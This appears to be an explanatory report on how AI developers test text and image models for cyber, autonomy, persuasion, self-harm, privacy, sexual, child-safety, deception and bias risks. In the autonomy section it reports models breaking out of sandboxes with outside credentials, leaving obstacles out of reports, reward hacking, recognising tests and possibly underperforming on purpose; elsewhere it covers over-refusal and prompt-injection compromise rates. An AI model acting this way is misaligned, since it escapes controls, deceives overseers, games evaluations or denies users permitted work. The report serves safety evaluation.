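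The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board. Funders could comment on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

### Cyberattack

Cybersecurity testers can often let a model attack a practice system and see whether the attack works, but nobody could responsibly do the equivalent with a biological weapon. The evidence about cyber capabilities is therefore more direct than the evidence about biological ones, and it has changed quickly. OpenAI treated its new models as High in cybersecurity in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra.

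On 3 September OpenAI released Astra, its first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company strengthened its protections and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers.

OpenAI also rates both GPT-6.2 models as Critical. In one internal test, a model had to exploit flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine to run code of its choosing. Astra 6.2 succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for the September model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The flaws had become public between June and August 2026, so the test mainly measured how well the models exploit known weaknesses. The security firm Irregular tested for unknown flaws,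 and Astra 6.2 found and exploited several in widely used systems. One would have let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission.

No model solved any of Irregular's 15 hardest challenges or broke into a fully protected target. This is consistent with the Critical rating, since a model can be dangerous to many well-protected systems and still fail against the best defended ones.

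A tester who reads only one reply may misjudge it for two reasons. First, an attacker works in steps, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, gaining access and moving further into the network, and a script that looks harmless could be the missing step. Second, the same script could belong to an engineer checking her own company's defences. Mozilla, for example, uses Claude models to find bugs in Firefox, and one of its engineers reports in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results. Security researchers have to judge whether a flaw is new and serious, and whether help with it would mainly benefit an attacker.

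Safeguards against dangerous answers can cause over-refusal, where a model refuses a request that its developer's own rules permit. Testing only for dangerous answers would miss this. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter limits make the GPT-6.2 models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes releasing one model in two forms to deal with this conflict between safety and usefulness. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict biology and cyber safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic maintains that its safeguards are just as robust, but red teamers would need to test that claim as well as the refusals.

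### Autonomous action and AI research

An AI system that can act on its own may cause harm its user never requested. Testers give it a task, place a restriction in its way and check whether it respects the restriction. They need software engineers who can build a convincing environment and read the record of what the model did.

Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement, but at 3.1%, a system running thousands of tasks a day could still break out often if similar situations arose in ordinary use.

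The final reply is especially poor evidence in this domain. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, so a user who read only the report could conclude that the task had gone smoothly. The tester has to compare the report with what the model did.

Independent testing has found that models vary widely in a related fault called reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a gap in the test instead of completing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan found rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios.

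Good test scores have become harder to trust because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Outputs from Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 contained suspicions of being tested more often than those from any other recent Claude model, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that a model could deliberately underperform when it recognises a capability test. Developers can partly compensate by monitoring real use. Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, internal transcripts and outside testers. For Mythos 5.2, the outside testers included the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities.

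AI research is a separate concern because a model that speeds up the development of its successors could make every other risk arrive sooner. Experienced machine-learning researchers have to judge whether the model is doing work that matters or only completing isolated exercises. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet its High threshold for self-improvement, which Sol does not meet.

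Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered the company's threshold for AI research. Mowshowitz disputes this, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, though he considers the two reasonably close in capability. Testing a single reply could not resolve the disagreement, because it is about the output of an entire company over months.

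### Persuasion

Google lists harmful manipulation as a severe risk, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Testers want to know whether and how a model can change what people believe or do. Social psychologists and political scientists are well suited to this work because they know how to measure attitudes before and after a conversation and compare the change with that in a control group.

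A reader can't reliably judge persuasion from the text. An aggressive message may look dangerous but convince nobody, and a series of friendly answers may persuade someone to give up medical treatment. A model can also adapt its argument to what the user revealed several messages earlier. A human or automated judge that scores replies one at a time would miss this.

Manipulation is also hard to define, since a doctor who talks a patient out of smoking is changing his behaviour too. A testing team has to define it before testing starts, for instance by counting false claims or pressure on a user's fears, or it will record good arguments as harm. This may help explain why companies disagree about where the domain belongs.

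### Self-harm and emotional dependence

Someone might talk to an assistant about poor sleep for an hour before mentioning suicidal thoughts. Testers need to know whether the model recognises the change, responds safely and keeps doing so if the user pushes back. They need clinical psychologists to write realistic conversations and judge the replies, and child safety specialists when the user could be under 18.

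Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that tests with single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, Kumari reports. The company called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. A refusal can itself be the wrong outcome, because an assistant that declines to continue may leave a frightened person with nobody to talk to.

OpenAI has begun testing this way. The contents of its October card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna list a mental health benchmark and simulated conversations with adversarial users. Simulated users let a developer run many long conversations without exposing a distressed person to an unsafe model.

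Emotional dependence is harder to simulate. Every reply in a long exchange may be kind and sensible while the user gradually stops calling his friends. A program that plays the user can show whether the model encourages dependence, but not whether a real person would become dependent. Researchers would have to follow real users for weeks or months to learn that, and provide care for anyone who got worse. Such a study would resemble the Hong trial more than an ordinary red-team session.

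### Private data

Testers check whether a text model repeats personal information from its training data, and whether an assistant connected to a person's email sends information to an outsider. Privacy engineers can trace where the data came from, and data protection lawyers can judge whether disclosing it was allowed.

Testers have to examine what a user could assemble over a whole conversation, because each answer may look harmless on its own. For example, a model could give a woman's workplace in one reply, her gym in another and her usual train in a third. A stalker could combine these to work out where she will be on a particular evening.

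The main danger for a connected assistant is a prompt injection hidden in an email or web page. Gray Swan tried 15 such attacks on a range of models and estimated a 94.3% probability of compromise for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates measure whether an attacker can take control. The loss of data then depends on what the assistant can access, so a team should give this domain more time when its product connects to private accounts.

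### Do catastrophic domains crowd out common harms?

Many more people ask an assistant about their health or relationships than about pathogens. Microsoft's usage records support this, since health dominated mobile use of Copilot. A critic could therefore object that developers spend scarce time on disasters that may never happen while vulnerable users get bad advice every day.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the objection some support. Its chapters on model safety, robustness, health and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) take up about 13 pages. Alignment and monitoring the model's behaviour take up about 50 pages before the chapter on catastrophic capabilities begins. Page counts are a poor measure of effort, since new kinds of test need more explanation than familiar ones. Even so, a parent wondering how Astra treats a depressed teenager would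 find much less to read than a researcher worried about an AI that evades its monitors.

The conflict is also plausible because serious testing takes so much time. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study spent around 22,000 hours in the laboratory to answer one question about novices and biology.

The closest OpenAI has come to a reply is an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, which explains how it tests the two groups of harms. OpenAI runs everyday safety tests, including those for mental health, at the models' lowest reasoning settings because these account for the vast majority of use. It tests dangerous capabilities at maximum effort to find their upper limit. The update also introduced OpenAI's first dedicated evaluations for users under 18. By this account, OpenAI tests for both catastrophic and common harms, each under the conditions where it is most likely to appear, rather than choosing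 between them.

Developers also have a practical argument for testing biological risks first. A virologist would be little help in judging conversations about self-harm, so cancelling a biology exercise wouldn't automatically improve mental health testing. Common harms also occur so often that developers can learn about them from real use after release, but they can't responsibly wait for a biological attack to learn about that risk.

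These arguments resolve only part of the objection. Specialists may not be interchangeable, but a developer can still shift the money that pays them, and the time before a launch, from testing for one harm to testing for another. Real use provides evidence only after people have been exposed to the harm. The cheap automated tests that let a developer cover common harms at scale are often the single-prompt tests that Anthropic criticised in November.

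Test results for the two groups of harms also have different consequences inside a company. A High or Critical rating under OpenAI's framework leads to stronger safeguards and sometimes restricted access, but the rating covers only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement, so a bad result on a mental health benchmark doesn't count towards it. Developers could reduce this imbalance without spending less time on biology by deciding before each release what result in tests with vulnerable users would delay the launch.

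## What image generators are tested for first

Testers of image generators look first at what a single picture shows, who is in it and whether a viewer would believe it shows something real. A picture can do harm as soon as it exists or someone believes it, without anyone following instructions. A sexual image of a child can be illegal to make or keep. A forged nude of a teacher violates her even if the pupil who made it shows it to only one friend. A false photograph of a fire at a polling station can keep voters at home before a journalist can check it.

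Some harmful images are easier to judge than harmful text. A reviewer can recognise a graphic injury in a second, while a biologist may need hours to find the mistake in a protocol. But a reviewer may not know the person in a picture or understand why it would hurt them. When OpenAI released 4o image generation in March 2025, it warned of bullying that "would only be apparent to the intended recipient". For example, a drawing of a boy next to a pig looks innocent to anyone who doesn't know that his classmates call him a pig. Testers can cover cases like this only if they write down a victim and an audience before generating images.

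### How OpenAI's tests changed from DALL-E 2 to Images 2.5

OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for faults in DALL-E 2 in February 2022, two months before first showing it to users, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. *DALL·E 2*, a summary in the newsletter Year 2049, lists the risks OpenAI found: explicit content, bias, harassment and exploitation, misinformation, economic effects, and copyright and trademarks.

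OpenAI dealt with several of these by excluding whole subjects. Its product page, *DALL·E 2*, describes a ban on violent, adult and political content and technical measures to prevent photorealistic faces of real people. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company also removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data. This made the model draw fewer women overall. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and targeted narrower categories such as graphic sexualisation, partly because the broad filters removed a disproportionate share of pictures of women. A team that strengthens its protection against sexual images should therefore repeat its tests for stereotyping.

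The DALL-E 3 system card of October 2023 includes weapons and sexual imagery among its subjects for red teaming, as well as the two that Ahmad and colleagues mention, misinformation and bias. In a trial with early users, fewer than 2.6% of more than 100,000 requests produced pictures of public figures, sometimes when the user had not named anyone. OpenAI then added further refusals and a check on finished pictures, and tested the result with 500 machine-written requests for public figures. The share of pictures showing a public figure fell from 2.5% in the early version to zero in the launch version. On 500 harder requests from the trial, about 0.7% still produced one.

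With 4o image generation, OpenAI stopped trying to block every picture of a public figure. It allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, and prohibited particular treatments of them, such as erotic or hateful ones. This permits political satire but makes testing harder, because a tester has to judge how a picture portrays a senator, while a tester of DALL-E 3 only had to check whether the senator appeared in it.

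OpenAI tested 4o with three kinds of material and measured both prohibited pictures and over-refusal. These are the results with all safeguards on:

| Test material | No prohibited picture | No over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations from human red teamers | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Machine-written conversations | 97.5% | 83.0% |
| Text prompts reflecting real use | 93.2% | 99.3% |

The system was worst at preventing prohibited pictures when tested on the material closest to ordinary use, so a planner can't assume that hostile prompts always give the worst result. OpenAI doesn't explain why this happened, and the mix of subjects may have differed between tests.

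OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, describes a thinking mode that can search the web and make several pictures from one request. The card identifies greater realism as the new danger, because it could make fake political or sexual pictures of real people more convincing. The September card for Images 2.5 repeats this warning almost word for word. Both cards also include tests for biological risks, and the September card adds tests of cyber capabilities.

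### Why photo editing needs its own tests

A generator that accepts only text may be able to draw a film star, because the star appears in many of its training pictures, but it hasn't learned what a particular nurse in a small town looks like. If users can upload photographs, the generator can copy her face from one, so anyone with a social media profile is a possible victim.

An edited photograph also keeps most of what was true in the original. If a landlord adds a burn mark to a picture of a tenant's worktop, the tenant's own kettle and tiles are still there and make the burn easier to believe. Images 2.5 keeps more of the original details than its predecessor when a user changes a setting or style. This would be as useful to the landlord as it is to someone who wants a new background for a family portrait.

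Testers have to vary the photographs as well as the instructions. With 50 photographs and 40 instructions, they have 2,000 combinations to try, compared with 40 for the instructions alone. They also need photographs of people who have agreed to let testers use their faces, including people who aren't famous.

OpenAI included uploads in its machine-written tests of 4o, but the test based on real use consisted only of text prompts. The results for Images 2.5 do not separate edited photographs from new pictures. A reader therefore can't tell whether the failure rate for edits, which would matter most to the nurse, is higher than the overall rate.

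### Sexual images of real people

Forged sexual images are among the harms an image team has most reason to test for first. Once people have shared an image, the victim can't get the copies back, and making one requires no laboratory or technical skill.

In the 4o tests, OpenAI used 364 erotic-content examples from human red teaming and 927 machine-written ones. With all safeguards on, the system produced no prohibited picture in 97.9% of the human examples and 99.2% of the machine-written ones. Erotic content includes pictures of invented characters, so these rates don't measure how often someone could have forged an erotic picture of a colleague. To measure that, a team would need to count images of real people separately, and private people separately from celebrities.

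Image generators sometimes produce sexual images that nobody asked for. An early version of DALL-E 3 occasionally responded to harmless requests with suggestive images, especially of women. OpenAI built a test from harmless requests that might produce such images and reduced the rate to 0.7% by launch. Red-teamers who specialize in abuse may not think to test for this, because they spend their time imitating people with bad intentions. Ordinary users making something like a birthday invitation are more likely to encounter it.

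The automated checks need testing too. The first version of DALL-E 3's sexual-image classifier recognised only 1 of 64 difficult pictures. After OpenAI improved the training data and how the classifier processed each picture, it recognised 50.

### Child sexual abuse material

CSAM is at least as severe, but the law limits what testers may generate, so developers rely heavily on testing their detection tools. For 4o, OpenAI compares every upload with known CSAM using software from Thorn, a child protection organisation. OpenAI rejects confirmed matches, bans the user and reports the material to NCMEC, the US clearing house for missing and exploited children. A classifier also checks uploads and generated pictures for abuse material that isn't yet in any database.

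At launch, OpenAI also prohibited users of 4o from editing photographs of children. It therefore needed a classifier to detect realistic children in uploads, which a developer can test with lawful pictures. On a set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the realistic children, missing about 33 of 1,113. However, 20% of the images it labelled as realistic children were not. Some of these may have been young-looking adults, whom OpenAI acknowledges the classifier can mistake for children.

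OpenAI deliberately chose this balance so that the system treats doubtful cases as children. Rejecting an adult's holiday photograph is an inconvenience, but missing a child could let someone make abuse material of that child. The same balance would be a poor choice for landscape photographs, where a false alarm prevents no harm. Teams should therefore set acceptable error rates before testing, based on the harm each kind of error allows.

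The 2026 cards mention several separate evaluations for the higher-risk categories involving minors. But the Images 2.5 results have no row for child safety, so the public can't compare this domain with the others.

### Deceptive pictures of people and events

DALL-E 3's red teamers produced realistic pictures of invented events, including political ones. They also tried to make official documents, but the generator rarely produced convincing ones and other software worked better. A forged certificate is a less important finding if forgers already have an easier way to make one. Red teamers make the same comparison with existing methods when they assess uplift in biology.

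That 2023 result is three years old, however. OpenAI described reliable text inside images as a new capability of 4o, and Images 2.0 can render dense text. A team that took documents off its testing list because of that result would have relied on a weakness that later versions no longer had.

Whether a picture deceives also depends on how people use it. A picture of a flooded high street is harmless on the cover of a novel but dangerous if someone posts it during a storm with a false place name. No check inside the generator can catch a caption added later. Testers should therefore begin with a claim that a deceiver might want to support, such as a false report of a bridge collapse, and test whether the generator can make the supporting picture. Photo editors and fact-checkers are well suited to judge the results. So are people who know the place, because a picture of a Lagos street needs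 to convince people in Lagos.

Counting only requests about politicians would miss much of this domain, such as a fabricated image of an explosion at a chemical plant, which could cause a panic. The Images 2.5 results split fabricated pictures of real people among the sexual category, the political category and "other", which explicitly includes fabricated or compromising depictions. There is therefore no single failure rate for the danger that OpenAI named as new in that version.

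### Violence, extremist symbols and self-harm

Violent pictures and extremist symbols often have legitimate uses. A history teacher may want a swastika in a poster about propaganda, and a novelist may want a battle scene on a cover. In 4o, OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic and fictional work, and hateful symbols in critical or educational settings. It tried to stop extremist propaganda and recruitment material, and graphic photorealistic violence in certain contexts.

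A tester can use pairs of requests that share a subject but differ in purpose, one permitted and one prohibited. A system that refuses both fails on the permitted one. Historians and specialists in extremism have to write the pairs, since a symbol that means nothing to most reviewers may be used for recruiting in one region.

The 4o results show that refusals can also block legitimate requests. On human red-team material about violence, abuse and hate, the chat model's refusals reduced the share of cases that produced prohibited pictures from 8.6% to 4.8%. But over-refusal rose from 8.3% to 20.5%, which would have turned away many teachers and novelists. Publishing only the drop in prohibited pictures would have left out this effect and made the refusals look like a clear success.

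OpenAI tried to prevent pictures that promote self-harm or give instructions for it, with extra protection for users it believed to be under 18. Clinicians should help write these tests, because a drawing of scars may encourage self-harm in one setting and illustrate recovery in another. The exchange may be a single request, unlike the conversations that testers simulate for text models, so there is little evidence of the user's state of mind. People who never used the generator may also see the picture later.

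Pictures that nobody would report can still cause a milder form of harm. The DALL-E 3 system card found that the generator defaulted to conventional ideals of beauty, which could make people unhappy with their own bodies. A single picture of a slim runner breaks no rule, but the harm comes from seeing the same body again and again.

### Stereotypes appear only across many pictures

To test for bias, a tester has to make the same request repeatedly and look at the whole set of images. One picture of a male doctor is no evidence of bias, since many doctors are men.

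Suppose a generator draws a woman in 20% of its pictures of doctors. The chance that five pictures all show men is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a tester who stopped at five could conclude that the generator never draws women doctors. With 20 pictures, the chance falls to 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

OpenAI made 20 pictures for each description when it compared DALL-E 3 with 4o. It measured how many descriptions produced more than one gender or race, and how evenly the people were spread. The evenness score is Shannon entropy, scaled so that 0 means everyone belongs to one group and 1 means all groups appear equally often:

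evenness = −(sum of p × log p over all groups) ÷ log n

Here p is a group's share of the pictures and n is the number of groups. For requests about a single person, the results were:

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people shown as male | 86% | 79% |
| Descriptions that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Evenness of gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Share of people shown as white | 90% | 67% |
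| Descriptions that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Evenness of race | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The overall share of men doesn't show how gender varies from one description to the next. A generator that drew only male surgeons and only female nurses could produce equal numbers of men and women overall and still stereotype both jobs. If every description had produced 79% men and 21% women, the evenness of gender would have been about 0.74. OpenAI reported 0.27 for 4o, and for 54% of the descriptions all 20 pictures showed the same gender. The generator probably defaulted to one gender for many descriptions.

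The choice of prompts matters as much as the number of images. In 2023, OpenAI found that DALL-E 3 tended to show people who looked white, young and female. In its 2025 comparison, 86% of the people shown were male. Both results may be right, because the prompts differed and OpenAI had also changed how the system rewrote them. A team that tests only occupations, for example, hasn't measured how its generator depicts people in general.

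An even split is not always the right target, and OpenAI says there is no single correct balance. A correction for bias can also go too far, and OpenAI tested whether its generators gave historically uniform groups the expected appearance. DALL-E 3 did so 92% of the time and 4o did so 97% of the time. Researchers had noticed that DALL-E 2 seemed to add words such as "black" and "female" to users' requests, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says early users flagged biased pictures, which helped the company evaluate its correction.

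### Copied likeness and protected work

An actor may object to an advertisement that uses her face even if nothing in it is sexual or false. The opt-out in 4o partly addresses this for public figures, and testers can check whether it works by entering the names of people who have opted out. It does little for a nurse who isn't a public figure, because she would first have to learn that someone was making pictures of her.

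OpenAI has refused requests for the style of living artists since DALL-E 3, including in 4o, and keeps a list of artists' names for this purpose. Testing with that list can confirm that the listed names trigger a refusal, but it can't find artists missing from it. Illustrators would be more useful testers here than security researchers, since they can recognise a colleague's style when the request doesn't name the artist.

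Image generators can also copy brands and characters. OpenAI acknowledged that DALL-E 3 might draw trademarked designs as part of a realistic scene and that the company could not anticipate every case. Judging whether a picture copies a protected work requires legal knowledge and a comparison with the original. An automated judge built to detect blood or nudity would not flag an exact copy of a famous cartoon.

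### From matching categories to judging outcomes

By the time it released Images 2.0, OpenAI had moved from what it calls "raw taxonomy-matching", which uses a list of prohibited categories, to an "outcome-based" evaluation of whether harmful pictures would result. Under the older approach, a request for a bloody battle might count as a failure because it matched the category of violence. Under the newer one, the result depends on what the user would have received, so the same request is safe if the system answered with a bloodless painting of knights. An innocent request that unexpectedly produced a nude would count as unsafe, even though the request matched no category.

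The Images 2.0 test shows how this works in standard mode:

1. OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to produce prohibited images.
2. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and the consensus was that 685 pictures, or 22.0%, broke policy.
3. The check on pictures caught 598 of the 685. The check on prompts caught 529, most of which the picture check had also caught.
4. Together the checks caught 658, which left 27 that would have reached the user.

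The prompt check made only 60 catches that the picture check would have missed. Without the prompt check, 87 prohibited pictures would have reached users instead of 27.

The 27 prohibited images that the checks missed were 3.9% of the prohibited images and 0.9% of all images in the test. An engineer improving them needs the first figure, which is the checks' miss rate. The second is closer to the unsafe-output rate. Neither estimates how often ordinary users see prohibited images, because every prompt in the test was hostile.

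An image generator's safety depends on how often it makes prohibited pictures as well as on how many of them the checks catch. In thinking mode, the checks caught 87.5% of prohibited pictures, compared with 96.1% in standard mode. But only 6.7% of thinking mode's pictures broke policy, because OpenAI had trained it to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture. As a result, 58 of its 6,944 pictures, or 0.8%, would have broken policy and reached the user, about the same share as in standard mode.

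OpenAI doesn't divide the 27 pictures by subject, so readers can't tell whether they are all slightly too bloody or include a forged nude of a real woman. An outcome-based test therefore still needs categories, which the Images 2.5 card provides.

### Images 2.5 results by category

OpenAI tested two models for Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, alongside Images 2.0. In the table below, the second and third columns are for Sunburst. The last three columns show the share of hostile prompts for which a prohibited picture reached the user.

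| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe, Sunburst | Unsafe, Flare | Unsafe, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
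| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

Sunburst has similarly low failure rates on sexual and political requests, but for different reasons. It blocked 89.1% of the sexual requests, so the user saw no picture. OpenAI doesn't specify which layer blocked them. Most political requests produced a picture that the grader considered safe.

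For sexual content, nearly all the protection comes from blocking, so an undetected fault in the checks could expose many people at once. The team should test each check separately and repeat the tests whenever one changes. For political content, more of the risk comes from pictures that pass the checks. A fact-checker should look at a sample of them, because a picture of a politician entering a hotel may break no rule but still help someone spread a false story.

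A planner should weigh each failure rate by the severity of the harm, as in the scoring rule for testing hours. Wrongdoing has the highest rate, 2.86%, but the category can include nonviolent offences. Because 100 pictures of shoplifting may do less damage than one forged nude, wrongdoing isn't necessarily the first priority.

The table also doesn't show that Images 2.5 is safer than Images 2.0. None of the differences in the share of unsafe pictures reaching users is statistically significant, including the overall fall from 1.64% to 1.09%. For extremism, the drop from 2.56% to zero may be a difference of only a picture or two. Both sets of figures are older than version 2.6, so they don't cover its animated images.

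Comparing results across cards is even riskier. The April card gives the share of pictures that would have reached users as 0.9% for Images 2.0 in standard mode, while the September card gives 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, which could come from new prompts, a different grader or changes to the system. The 4o results from 2025 use yet another method. Any trend in a chart from 4o to Images 2.5 would therefore partly reflect changes in the tests.

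### T2ISafety and other developers' priorities

Researchers outside the companies group the harms differently. *T2ISafety*, a benchmark for image generators by Li, Shi and colleagues, has three main domains. Fairness covers gender, age and race. Toxicity covers sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing content. Privacy covers public figures, identity documents and intellectual property. These 12 tasks divide into 44 narrower categories.

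This list includes stereotyping and copyright, which are both missing from the Images 2.5 table. OpenAI published detailed measurements of stereotyping for 4o, but the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 have none. But none of the benchmark's 12 tasks is specifically about deception, self-harm or child safety, so a picture of an invented explosion might be judged neither toxic nor private and pass. A team could use the two lists to check each other, but it would be unwise to rely on either alone.

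Li and colleagues tested 15 models with 2,669 prompts. Most of the models had more trouble with race than with any other part of fairness. When the target is an even split, the fairness score equals one minus the evenness score, so lower is better. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, scored 0.002 for gender but 0.286 for race, so a team that checked only gender would have found almost no unfairness.

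Newer models were not reliably safer. SDXL, an earlier Stable Diffusion model, gave safe results for 82.6% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 60.0% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. A developer that carries over its testing priorities from the previous version should therefore repeat the old tests before shifting time to other risks.

The researchers also tried methods that remove unwanted concepts from a model. The most effective one raised the safety rate for sexual content in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 39.1% to 89.9%, but only from 47.9% to 68.2% for disturbing content. A method can therefore succeed in the domain that gets the most attention and still leave a serious problem in another. Among the automated judges, commercial models refused to classify the gender, age and race of people in pictures, so a team that uses a general-purpose judge to measure stereotyping may get refusals. Specialised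 detectors became much less accurate on images from outside their own test sets.

Li and colleagues based their categories partly on the rules that OpenAI, Midjourney, Google, Stability AI and Amazon set for users or apply when moderating content, so company policies already influence what outside researchers look for. These policies show what each company prohibits, but not how many hours it spent on each subject or how often its safeguards fail.

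Microsoft's priorities for its MAI-Image models, explicit violence, nudity and child safety, match much of OpenAI's list, but similar priorities are not evidence of equal protection. OpenAI's rates describe a model with several checks around it, so they don't apply to an open model run without those checks. A company running such a model would have to do its own tests, beginning with photographs of private people if its product lets users upload them.

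## Image models that write and text models that read images

Some differences between the two lists come from limits that newer systems don't have. Early image generators garbled most words, so testers had little reason to look for written instructions in the images. Early text models accepted only text, so nobody could show one a photograph of a stranger and ask where she lived. Today an image generator can fit a page of instructions into a diagram, and leading text models accept pictures.

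OpenAI (2025) linked the new risks of 4o image generation to a change in design. DALL·E used diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it into a picture. 4o image generation is part of ChatGPT and builds its output piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. Images 2.0 added more capabilities a year later. According to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*, the model has more recent knowledge, intended to improve infographics and teaching materials, and its thinking mode can make up to eight linked pictures in one pass. Such a series can show a whole procedure, such as assembling a bookcase or preparing a poison.

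### The April test for biological risk

For the Images 2.0 card of April 2026, OpenAI tested whether the model could draw useful instructions for causing biological harm. Its staff wrote prompts for infographics and other pictures that could help a novice make dangerous substances such as biotoxins (poisons from living things). A bioweapons expert reviewed the pictures and found that, in limited cases, they were accurate enough that they might help a novice.

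OpenAI responded by setting its safeguards as if Images 2.0 had High capability in biology. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, and the monitor applies this policy to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. A filter that checked only the chat text would miss instructions written inside a diagram.

OpenAI assembled 772 images in this risk category to test the monitor. It found that the monitor's recall (the share of dangerous images it catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) were comparable to those of its text systems, but the card gives neither figure. If recall were 95%, the monitor would miss about 39 of 772 dangerous images. Low precision would mostly affect people such as a biology teacher who wants a diagram of how a toxin blocks a nerve.

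The finding of possible uplift is hard to weigh. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many prompts it tried or how many pictures worried the expert, so "limited cases" could mean two in 20 or two in 2,000. The expert judged the content of the pictures, but no novice was asked to follow them. Text models gave the beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial little measurable help, but the beginners preferred YouTube, which suggests that a good picture might help where written instructions fail.

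The result still justifies putting biology on an image team's list. In the earlier scoring example, the team gave biology an exposure score of 1 and only 20 of the image generator's 120 hours. If the team raised that score to 2 because of the April finding, biology's weight would double from 10 to 20 and its share would rise to about 34 hours.

### How OpenAI's reasoning on cyber risk changed

OpenAI did not test Images 2.0 for cyber capabilities. It reasoned that image models can't create and execute code in a way that would scale up cyberattacks or enable AI self-improvement, so it had no evidence of meaningful risk in either category.

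This argument is stronger for running code than for writing it. A generator that renders dense text can draw a short program that a person can copy out and run. Copying by hand would slow an attacker down, but ordinary software can also read text from images. The argument suggests that the image model itself is unlikely to carry out large automated attacks, but it doesn't settle whether the model's pictures could help a human attacker.

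In the Images 2.5 card, dated 8 September 2026, OpenAI used the argument only for self-improvement. It tested both cyber and biology with a new method:

1. OpenAI adapted questions from its existing tests of language models.
2. It told the image model to produce a picture containing visible working and a final answer.
3. It graded only the final answer in the picture, using the original test's criteria.

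Neither model, Sunburst or Flare, crossed the High threshold in cyber or biology, but OpenAI kept the High-level safeguards for biology as a precaution.

| Domain | April: Images 2.0 | September: Images 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Expert review of instructive pictures; possible novice uplift in limited cases | Adapted questions; below High |
| Cybersecurity | No test, because image models can't create and execute code at scale | Adapted questions; below High |
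| AI self-improvement | No test, for the same reason | No test, for the same reason |

OpenAI doesn't explain why it began testing for cyber risk, but the change was sensible because a negative test result is better evidence of low risk than an argument that the risk is unlikely.

### What an answer inside a picture measures

The September method measures how much of a model's knowledge and reasoning appears in its pictures. It lets OpenAI ask image generators and language models the same underlying questions. The visible working matters because language models often do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps, and an image model without room to do the same might look less capable than it is.

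However, an image model may score low either because it gets the answer wrong or because it draws the right answer badly. If the answer is the name of an enzyme and the model misspells it, the grader may mark it wrong. A later version could then score higher simply because its lettering had improved. A developer could separate the two causes by having people check a sample of the answers marked wrong for drawing errors.

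Grading only the final answer can also miss a useful method in the working. The method could be there even if the conclusion is wrong, and an attacker might learn more from it than from the answer.

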